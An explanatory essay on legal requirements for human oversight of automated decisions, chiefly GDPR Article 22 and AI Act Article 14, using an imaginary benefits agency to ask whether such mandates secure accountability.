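# Legal Requirements for Human Oversight of Automated Decisions, and Whether They Secure Accountability

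## What a human-oversight mandate is

A human-oversight mandate is a legal rule requiring that a person take part in, supervise or be able to review an automated decision. Many legislatures have adopted such rules in response to public bodies and companies using software to decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare payment, a loan or a job interview. The two best-known mandates are in European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk.

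### One decision, from data to outcome

An imaginary benefits agency wants to stop paying people who are no longer entitled to their benefit. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes decisions of this sort as a chain in which an organisation collects data, a model produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. At the agency, the data are claimants' declarations, payroll records from the tax office and a history of past payments. A model built on earlier cases of overpayment uses these data to produce a score that estimates how likely each claimant is to have lost entitlement. The software flags every claim that scores above a threshold set by managers. The outcome is suspension, so payments stop and the agency sends the claimant a letter.

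On an ordinary day the model flags 300 claims. The agency does not allow the software to stop payments by itself, so one caseworker must approve each flag first. If she spends her entire 7.5-hour day on this, without breaks, she has 90 seconds for each file.

### Where a human can stand

The caseworker acts after the flag and before the outcome, but the agency could have placed her elsewhere in the process. A human's position is usually described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this spatial metaphor hides the point that matters, which is what happens when the human does nothing. When a human is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but she can stop, change or reverse it.

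An approval requirement and a veto window produce different results when the caseworker does nothing. Under the agency's present rule, which requires her approval, no claim is suspended if she is off sick and nobody replaces her. If the flags instead took effect at five o'clock unless she vetoed them, the same absence would cause 300 people to lose their money. Baum and Laux treat the step from approval to veto as a change of kind, and this example suggests they are right. An influential engineering scale of automation places the two arrangements on neighbouring rungs, implying that a veto window gives the machine only a little more authority.

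A human on the loop can also intervene at different times. She may watch the system as it runs and intervene at once. She may review the logs every week, in which case her corrections affect next week's claims but not those already suspended. Or she may act in advance, by setting limits within which the software must operate and revising them as results come in. The agency's managers exercise this last kind of control if they revise the threshold in light of experience, and their choice determines how many files the caseworker receives. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises, add a more distant position, "human-in-command", in which someone decides when and how to use the system, if at all, without necessarily following individual cases. A director who reads monthly statistics and could switch the model off would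 fit that description.

A human can also enter after the outcome, when the person affected complains. The reviewer then reopens a single decision that has already taken effect. This takes the agency little work, because only the contested files need attention, but it shifts the burden of starting the process to the claimant, who often does not know that there is something to contest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight. The EDPS also regards oversight during live operation as the most consequential form, since a human can then still intervene before an output takes effect. A suspension can harm someone living from one payment to the next even if it is reversed six weeks later.

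### Three kinds of mandate

Lawmakers have turned these positions into three kinds of legal rule.

The oldest type of mandate restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made with no human involvement that counts in law. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" where it has legal or similarly significant effects. The rule is negative in form and does not specify what the human should do. An organisation can avoid it by involving someone in the decision, provided that the involvement is real enough to count.

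A right to human review applies after a decision is made, at the request of the person affected. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, for example, if a bank makes a solely automated decision under the exceptions for contractual necessity or explicit consent, the customer can at least give their side of the case, challenge the outcome and have a person step in. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a statute that authorises the automation, which must itself contain suitable safeguards.

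Organisations also have a duty to design and staff oversight, whether or not anybody complains. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system's provider to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems.

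These rules can conflict. If the caseworker's approval counts as real involvement, the agency's suspensions are no longer solely automated, and the GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions no longer apply. The claimant loses the right to ask for a human later but has a human involved now, which is better for the claimant only if that human looks at the file. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared overseer who can intervene, but is not needed for each decision, may protect people better than one who must click "approve" every time.

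### How the mandates arose

The European line begins in France. In early 1974 the press and the public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifier for each person across all public registers. The prime minister forbade departments to link further files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards. The commission's members looked for actual violations of liberty by computer and found few, according to their report (Commission Informatique et libertés, 1975). They were concerned about the future, because the number of computers in French administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, and very large files on taxpayers, patients and jobseekers were in preparation. One heading in the report calls for people to be able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers.

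Parliament took up that concern in its data protection law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*. Section 2 contains two prohibitions about decisions that involve an appraisal of human conduct. A court may not base such a decision on automated processing that describes a person's profile or personality, and an administrative body or private party may not base one *solely* on such processing. In the French text of the final bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the word *seul* ("sole") before *fondement* ("basis") makes the second prohibition weaker. Administrative bodies and private parties could therefore use such processing if the decision also had another basis, and later European law built on this weaker formula. Section 3 added a right to know and to dispute the data and the reasoning used in automated processing.

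Few countries followed at first. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) names only Portugal and Spain, which did so in the early 1990s. The EU then generalised the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

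The European Commission, which drafted the Directive, gave one reason in 1990 and another in 1992. In 1990 it wrote that powerful institutions held extensive profiles of individuals, and that a person would lose the capacity to influence decisions if an institution judged only their "data shadow". In 1992 it wrote that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Requiring a human in the process might address the first concern, if that human listens to the person concerned, but it does not address the second, which arises when a human is already making the decision.

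The drafters seem to have recognised some of this. Their 1992 commentary, which Bygrave quotes, allowed data processing as an aid to decisions but insisted that "human judgement must have its place". An employer should not reject a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A bank could grant loans by score alone, but after a bad score it should protect the applicant, for example by delaying its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. A cash machine that refused money to a customer over the credit limit was outside the rule because it did not evaluate the customer's personality.

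The word "solely" was still difficult to interpret. Bygrave proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated when no person exercises real influence over its outcome, even if the organisation formally attributes it to someone. This already covers a decision that a caseworker signs without reviewing. He rejected a strict reading, under which no decision would qualify because people write the programs. He was still pessimistic about the article's practical force, and compared it to a house of cards because the right depended on several conditions and collapsed if any one of them failed.

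The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 directly succeeds Article 15, and Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) compare the two in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*. The new article expressly names profiling, at a time when companies were inferring people's traits on a scale that the drafters of 1995 had only anticipated. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rule. According to Rijo, since February 2026 UK law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records.

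The AI Act of 2024 arose from a different concern. It treats AI systems much as safety law treats machines, as products that can harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 14 requires human oversight aimed at preventing or minimising those risks. In Principle explains that the requirement also rests on a principle of human autonomy from the 2019 guidelines, which holds that people should keep the final say over how AI systems are used. The Act expects a person to understand the system, watch it and catch its failures, which is much more than the French rule of 1978 demanded. That rule required only that the machine's output not be the sole basis for a decision.

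Legislators have tended to assume that people can do that, though it is an empirical question. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm does something badly and insert a human to make up for it, as if the two sets of strengths would simply add together.

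### Ninety seconds a file

An overseer is the natural person who carries out the oversight, usually an employee of the organisation that uses the system, such as the benefits agency's caseworker. Some scholars reserve the word for people who do the job properly. Baum and Laux would require that the overseer be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The wider sense is more useful for examining the law because it leaves open whether the overseer achieves anything.

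Her main power is the override, a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation. If the model flags a claim and she leaves it in payment, she has overridden the model. An override is not necessarily a correction, since the model may have been right.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping can both keep the caseworker from using that power well. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Suppose a file contains a recent letter from an employer showing that the claimant's job has ended. The caseworker reads the letter, assumes the model's output already reflects it, and approves the suspension. The model, however, uses payroll data from the previous month. She has formed a view, but she has given the model's flag more weight than the letter. Rubber-stamping is approving a system's outputs as a matter of routine, without weighing them. A caseworker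 who does this approves the suspension without opening the letter.

The two often occur together, but they have different causes and probably different remedies. A caseworker may rubber-stamp while thinking the model is poor, because she has 299 other files or because her manager counts approvals. Training her to distrust the software would do little about either problem. If she spent ten minutes on one claim in ten, she would use up 18,000 of her 27,000 seconds and have about 33 seconds for each of the other 270 claims. The average of ninety seconds per claim is sometimes enough, because, as the EDPS notes, the time a reviewer needs depends on the task. In that time the caseworker could confirm that the agency had recorded the same claim twice, but she could hardly establish whether two people who share an address are living as a couple.

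Some agencies have formally given staff oversight of automated results under working conditions that discouraged careful review. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many sent them through without proper review while performance targets rewarded volume.

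The EDPS warns that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for what a system does. In the imaginary agency, a claimant whose payments have stopped might ask why and be told that a trained officer reviewed the case and approved the suspension. That is true, but the officer had a minute and a half, did not choose the model or the threshold, and may not be able to explain the score. This leaves open whether her approval makes the agency answerable for the decision or only gives it someone to name.

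## What accountability requires and how an overseer is meant to supply it

Whether the caseworker's approval makes the agency answerable depends on what accountability means. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, which often covers any quality people want an institution to have, and an outsider can check it against the facts.

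### Actor, forum and consequences

Suppose the caseworker suspends the claimant's payments despite the employer's letter about the lost job, and the claimant appeals to a tribunal. The agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The agency must explain what it did and why. It relied on payroll records, the model flagged the claim, and the caseworker approved the suspension. The tribunal can ask why the caseworker did not act on the letter. It then gives judgement and can order the agency to restore the payments.

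The agency would be accountable even if it won, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, the agency would only be supplying information. He refers to consequences rather than sanctions because many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to punish, and because a forum may also approve of what it hears.

Several practices that are often called accountability fall outside this definition. If the agency publishes the model's error rate, it is being transparent. That may help a forum later, but no forum is yet examining the agency's conduct. If the agency asks claimants' associations for their views before buying the software, it is consulting them. When managers set the threshold, they exercise control, which Bovens treats as a wider category that includes orders, budgets and rules issued in advance. The caseworker's power to stop a suspension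 is also control. She uses it before the outcome, whereas accountability concerns what somebody has already done. An override therefore does not make anyone accountable, though somebody may later have to account for it.

A public body usually faces several forums at once. Ministers answer to parliament for the agency, auditors examine its spending, courts examine whether it acted lawfully, and claimants' groups press for explanations. Bovens calls this "the problem of many eyes", because the forums apply different standards. An auditor might commend the agency for stopping overpayments within a day while a tribunal finds the same practice unlawful. The caseworker probably appears before none of these forums. According to Bovens, in most public organisations the head answers to the outside world and the staff answer to their superiors.

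### Causation, liability and blame

Someone who asks who was responsible for the suspension may want to know who caused it. The caseworker was partly the cause, since under the approval rule the payments would have continued if she had not approved the suspension. The analysts who built the model on month-old payroll data and the managers who chose the threshold also contributed. But the people who cause a result may not be the ones who have to answer for it. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a suspension without having heard of it, while a payroll clerk whose late entry contributed to it may never have to explain anything.

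Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. A court might order the agency to pay damages while the caseworker owes nothing. The agency might also settle on the first day, paying the claimant in full without explaining how the suspension happened. The conditions for liability vary between branches of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

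Blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong, and it requires no procedure, so a newspaper can blame the caseworker without asking her anything. Accountability need not end in blame. A tribunal that learns how many files she had that day may excuse her and criticise her managers.

### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

Bovens's definition does not settle who ought to face the forum. The agency could question the caseworker, judge her and dismiss her over a suspension she had no real chance of preventing, and the process would still meet the definition. Two philosophical accounts, one about learning machines and the other mainly about weapons, propose what a person must have before such treatment is fair.

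Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. By describing what an ordinary machine will do, the operating manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

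Machines that learn while in use do not fit this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings. Some errors are also unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to bear responsibility for them fairly, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap.

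Matthias considered a remedy like an oversight mandate in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. He called it "the trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume the responsibility, and he dismissed it because if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. That argument applies less well to the benefits agency, where the model is useful because it picks 300 files out of a much larger number, and a caseworker could in principle examine those 300. His other objections apply better. A human cannot supervise a machine that has information she lacks, or one that works too fast and with too many variables for her to follow, and sometimes supervision costs too much. At the agency, the caseworker may be unable to explain the score, and there are not enough staff to investigate 300 claims a day.

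The gap may also be narrower than its name suggests. Matthias is mainly concerned with particular outputs, and he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without a proper warning. By the same reasoning, the agency's managers could be responsible for using a model they know to be wrong in, say, one case in ten, even though they could not have predicted which cases. Matthias objects that a statistical fact does not guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible. His objection seems right about any single error, but it does not excuse the decision to use the model. In a later interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

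Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what kind of control would prevent such a gap. They developed their theory in the debate about autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to automated decisions based on machine learning. They argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough, because someone can press a button whenever a light comes on and still lack the information or the options to influence anything that matters. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

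Tracking means that the whole system, including the people who operate it, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge and asks what would happen if the facts were different. Let P be the statement that a claimant is no longer entitled to benefit. The agency's process tracks P if both of these conditionals hold:

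- If P were true, the process would indicate P.
- If P were false, the process would not indicate P.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The agency's model fails in a similar way when it uses last month's payroll and flags someone whose job has just ended. A caseworker who reads the letter and stops the suspension corrects the process for that claim. A process need not be infallible to pass, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose. The process must follow reasons as well as facts. If parliament decided that nobody should lose benefit in the month after a bereavement, a process that kept suspending bereaved claimants would fail the tracking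 condition even with perfect payroll data.

Tracing means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Crick (2026), summarizing the condition in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that such people must be able to understand their role and bear responsibility for the consequences. The standard illustration is a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he had chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. A pilot ought to check, or have others check, that the aircraft's automated systems will let him do what he should in an emergency. If he neglects this and the systems later prevent him from acting, responsibility traces back to his neglect. If the design was at fault and he was not, it traces back to the designers.

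The caseworker's responsibility also depends on what happened earlier. If she skipped a training session that would have taught her that the payroll data lag by a month, she is partly responsible for the wrongful suspension. If nobody offered such a session and she had 299 other files, the responsibility lies with whoever organised the work.

Neither condition requires a person at the moment of decision. A system may track the reasons of its designers, policymakers or legislators, and responsibility may trace to any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ends. Their theory better supports demanding control across the organisation than requiring someone to approve each file.

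### The argument for oversight mandates

Lawmakers seldom spell out why a human at the decision should produce accountability. Their reasoning seems to run as follows.

1. Someone must answer for a decision that has serious effects on a person.
2. A machine cannot answer for it.
3. Under an oversight mandate, a person with the information and authority to change the decision takes part in it or supervises it.
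4. In practice that person can notice bad outputs and acts on them.
5. A forum can identify that person or the organisation, question them, and impose consequences that match the control they had.

Therefore, the mandate secures accountability.

Premises 1 and 2 can be granted. Few people would deny that somebody should answer for stopping a household's income. For premise 2, *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the usual legal reason that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. It adds that such a system can neither compensate a victim nor be deterred by a penalty.

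Premise 3 is a claim about what the law demands, and it depends largely on how informed and powerful the person has to be. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach her own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee and adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crootof and colleagues apply much the same standard to responsibility, which they say a human may legitimately bear if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

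Premise 4 is an empirical claim that psychologists can test, and accountability depends on it. A forum can question and penalise an overseer who carelessly missed an obvious error. But if she missed it because hardly anyone could have caught it under those conditions, she lacked the control that her title implied, and she can fairly face only lesser consequences.

Premise 5 fails if no forum is open to the claimant, if the forum cannot find out what happened, or if it penalises someone out of proportion to what they could have done. The reason for requiring proportion is given both by Matthias and by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Without that requirement, an agency could satisfy the argument by offering a scapegoat, the danger that the researcher Madeleine Elish describes with the term "moral crumple zone".

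### If the organisation can answer for itself

As worded, premise 5 allows the forum to question either the overseer or the organisation. If the forum can hold the organisation to account directly, premises 1, 2 and 5 seem to suffice, and the overseer's purpose becomes unclear.

Bovens's discussion of "the problem of many hands" makes this a practical question, because so many people handle a decision in a large organisation that outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. He describes four ways for a forum to respond. It can treat the organisation as a single actor. It can summon the person at the top, who answers for everyone and deals with subordinates internally. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution,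 which he considers the fairest way to decide on sanctions. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation to account because they then don't have to identify the individuals at fault. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in philosophy, that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent.

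An overseer is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability in Bovens's sense. A hypothetical agency in Northtown is accountable even though nobody there looks at individual suspensions, because a tribunal can obtain its records, question its managers about the model and order compensation. In Southtown a caseworker approves every suspension, but her agency is not accountable, because neither she nor the agency has to explain the decisions to anyone. The argument for mandates therefore works only as a claim that an overseer adds something to institutions that can already question the organisation and impose consequences.

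A log may record only the score and the time of approval, but a caseworker who weighed the file can also tell the tribunal why she thought the claimant had lost entitlement. She can do so only if she had reasons at the time, and the agency could also ask an employee to reconstruct the case afterwards. Expecting questions might also make her more careful. Bovens observes that actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust their conduct, so a caseworker who knows that a tribunal may ask about the letter has a reason to open it.

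A forum may also be able to hold an individual to account when it cannot do the same to the organisation. When Bovens wrote in 2007, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted that both central and local government could be criminally liable. Where a public body was immune, a prosecutor might still charge an official. But this is a weak argument for overseers, because criminal responsibility requires the knowledge and opportunity that a hurried overseer is least likely to have.

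The caseworker's presence may even reduce the organisation's accountability, as the EDPS warns, if the forum holds only the officer who signed to account. She then answers for the whole organisation merely because she belongs to it. Bovens objects to this with the example of financial irregularities at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where it matters greatly whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts or a statistician who only processed data.

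### Other reasons for involving a human

Lawmakers may want human oversight for reasons that have little to do with accountability. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human overseer and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, adapt general rules to individual circumstances, counter bias | Acting on the employer's letter |
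| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Halting all suspensions after a corrupted payroll file arrives |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can understand and dispute | Explaining the suspension in the letter to the claimant |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Hearing the claimant before payments stop |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Answering for the approval, fairly or not |
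| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Featuring in the agency's assurances to the press |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Limiting how many suspensions take effect in a day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | Keeping a post that managers would otherwise cut |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Entering data and reporting results by telephone |

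Correction is the most familiar of these reasons. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed, which is still a terrible error rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the figures do not isolate the effect of review.

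Giving reasons calls for different abilities. An explanation lets people decide whether to accept a decision or how to contest it. A 2021 study cited by Crootof and colleagues found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them. A human can therefore make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons she gives are the real ones. If the caseworker does not understand the score, any explanation of it she writes to the claimant is a rationalisation.

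The argument from dignity continues the old European worry about the "data shadow". Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the argument from a weak one. In the strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, and a decision by software treats the person it affects as an object. In the weak form, respect depends on what the human does, such as considering the person's circumstances or giving them a chance to object.

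A caseworker who clicks "approve" without opening the file would satisfy the strong form, taken literally, yet the claimant, who never meets her, seems no less of an object as a result. A more persuasive version in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, holds that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can grasp what a prison stay or the loss of benefits is like, and that the same person must decide the case. On this view, neither compensation nor a more accurate model would make up for a missing hearing. This may be the best reason for insisting on a human, but it supports a hearing before a decision-maker and does little to justify having an official silently approve flags. Crootof and colleagues also note that other harms can outweigh the concern for dignity, including harms to dignity itself. A person whom a sympathetic official wrongly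 accuses of fraud has suffered such a harm.

### How one person's roles conflict

The roles require different powers. To correct errors, the caseworker must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons, she needs some understanding of how the system reached it, but not necessarily the power to change it. To absorb liability, she only needs to be present. A rule that requires human involvement can therefore be met by giving her a job in which she takes complaints but can do nothing about them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a motor-vehicle office clerk who tells an angry customer, "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk helps people use the system and takes the blame for its inflexibility, but does not correct its errors.

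Slowing the process can help or harm the people it affects. If the caseworker spends ten minutes on each file, she finishes 45 in a day and leaves 255 waiting. Because suspensions need her approval, those 255 claimants keep their payments in the meantime. This protects the ones who are entitled but may leave others with larger overpayments to repay. If the software were deciding new applications instead, 255 applicants would wait without an income.

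Attention to individual circumstances can also conflict with equal treatment. A caseworker who hears claimants in person will learn things that the model cannot represent, but she may also be more lenient with those who tell their story well. Crootof and colleagues warn that officials who tailor every decision lose one of the main benefits of an algorithm, its consistent treatment of similar cases.

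Some conflicts are harder to see because people defend one role by appealing to another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that a human must remain to catch errors, and sometimes they are right. But protecting doctors' jobs is a mistake if those doctors injure more patients, and a legislature that accepts the argument about errors without testing it may never consider requiring a better algorithm instead. Accountability can also conflict with correcting errors. If the agency disciplines the caseworker when she wrongly leaves a claim in payment, but never when she approves a wrongful suspension, she has a good reason to agree with the model. Holding her accountable in this way makes her worse at correcting the model's errors.

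### Three aims of oversight under the AI Act

In a June 2025 article, Corrêa and colleagues, three researchers at KU Leuven, similarly distinguish three ways in which human oversight under the AI Act is supposed to make decisions fairer. An overseer may counteract bias, which serves non-discrimination. She may be someone the law can hold liable, which serves accountability. She may also bring empathy, like a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings at home. The researchers conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims, and give four reasons.

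Their main reason is how the Act divides the work between provider and deployer. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures without knowing much about where the deployer will use the system, and the Act does not require the two to cooperate before first use. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers that way, but by then the system is already in use. The people with these duties may therefore lack the knowledge or means to fulfil them, and accountability is misplaced.

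They also find that the Act concentrates on technical measures, such as interfaces, and does not explicitly require organisational ones. This risks placing too much of the burden on the overseeing employee, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They propose that the deployer identify and test her tasks before assigning them. Their third criticism is that explanations may not help an overseer as the Act's drafters assumed. People often treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and do not examine it, so it can increase their trust even when the system is malfunctioning. Finally, the Act does not expressly guarantee the overseer enough time.

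Corrêa and colleagues analyse a legal text, so their paper cannot show how deployers will behave, and a careful deployer could supply much of what the text leaves out. Their treatment of accountability is also looser than Bovens's. They write that oversight makes it easier to allocate liability to overseers, which may be true of a doctor who confirms a diagnosis after examining the patient. Allocating liability to the caseworker, however, would weaken accountability unless her share of the liability matched her share of the control. Their discussion of timing shows how little control she may have. A deployer may want its staff to form a view of a case before they see the system's output, because this reduces over-reliance, but if the provider has designed the screen to display the output first, the deployer and the caseworker may both be unable to work in that order.

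## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions made solely by machine

Under premise 3 of the argument for oversight mandates, an informed person with authority must take part in a decision or supervise it. Article 22 of the GDPR instead applies only to decisions in which no such person has taken part, and it forbids them unless they fall under one of three exceptions. Whether the article binds the imaginary benefits agency therefore depends on whether the law counts the caseworker who approves 300 suspensions a day as such a person.

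### When the article applies

According to Rijo, Article 22 applies only when an organisation has made a decision about someone, the processing behind it was wholly automated, and the effect on that person is legal or similarly significant.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU Court of Justice reads the word broadly enough to cover a calculation as well as a final yes or no. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability. The 1995 Directive covered only decisions based on this kind of evaluation, but Article 22's phrase "automated processing, including profiling" also covers decisions made without it. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gave the example of a speeding fine that follows automatically from a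 camera reading.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. The agency's suspensions clearly qualify. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most online advertising falls below the threshold, according to Rijo, but losing access to a platform on which one earns a living meets it.

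### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. The Working Party read this narrowly, so automation is not necessary if the organisation has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to make the initial selection, whereas an employer with forty could read them. A benefits agency could hardly rely on consent, because claimants who depend on the payment are in no position to refuse, so it would need a statute authorising the automated decision.

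The safeguards depend on which exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) lets the person demand human review and contest the decision. The Working Party expected the reviewer to examine all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies, and to be able to change the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, that statute's safeguards apply instead, and these may be weaker or stronger than those in Article 22(3).

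The right to contest a decision provides only limited accountability. The person exercises it against the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and Article 22(3) does not require the reviewer to be independent of that organisation. A bank can therefore satisfy the provision by having one of its own employees review the decision. The customer gets an explanation and perhaps a better result, but the bank does not yet have to justify its decision to an outside body.

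Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special-category data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, a solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards. This rule would apply to an agency that automated decisions on disability benefits, because those decisions use health data.

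### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

Article 22(1) says that a person "shall have the right" not to be subject to these decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this allows an organisation to automate its decisions until somebody objects, or makes such decisions unlawful from the start unless an exception applies.

The article's wording and its position in the chapter on individuals' rights support the first reading. But that reading makes the exceptions hard to explain, because an organisation that could automate freely until someone objected would have little reason to obtain explicit consent beforehand. The Working Party preferred the second reading, partly because recital 71 describes the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise not allowed.

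The Court of Justice settled the matter on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), holding that the provision lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that a breach does not depend on the individual invoking it. This matters for accountability because claimants often do not know that software decided their case, so a right that depended on their objection would protect mainly the well informed. Under a prohibition, a regulator can investigate without waiting for a claimant to object, and the organisation has to show that an exception applies.

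### What counts as human involvement

The word "solely" still lets an organisation avoid Article 22 by involving a human in the decision. The Working Party tried to limit this in guidelines known as WP251, which it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The EDPB endorsed them on the day the GDPR began to apply. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them.

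This is close to the relative reading that Bygrave proposed in 2000, under which only real influence counts. It is also demanding if taken literally. The caseworker has formal authority to leave a claim in payment, and presumably the competence. But she will not consider all the relevant data in 90 seconds when the file contains an employer's letter, a payment history and a dispute about an address. The agency's suspensions would probably still be solely automated under the guidelines' wording.

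The WP251 guidelines do not specify how much time a reviewer needs, how often she should disagree with the machine, or whether one careless approval makes an otherwise careful process automated. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), addressed some of these practical questions in guidance on meaningful human intervention that it opened to consultation in March 2025. WP251 deals mainly with the reviewer's powers, while the Dutch guidance also covers working conditions, such as time pressure and unclear screens, that can affect her decisions. The AI Act sets a different standard, since its duty of effective oversight applies to high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision.

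### Scores that another organisation relies on

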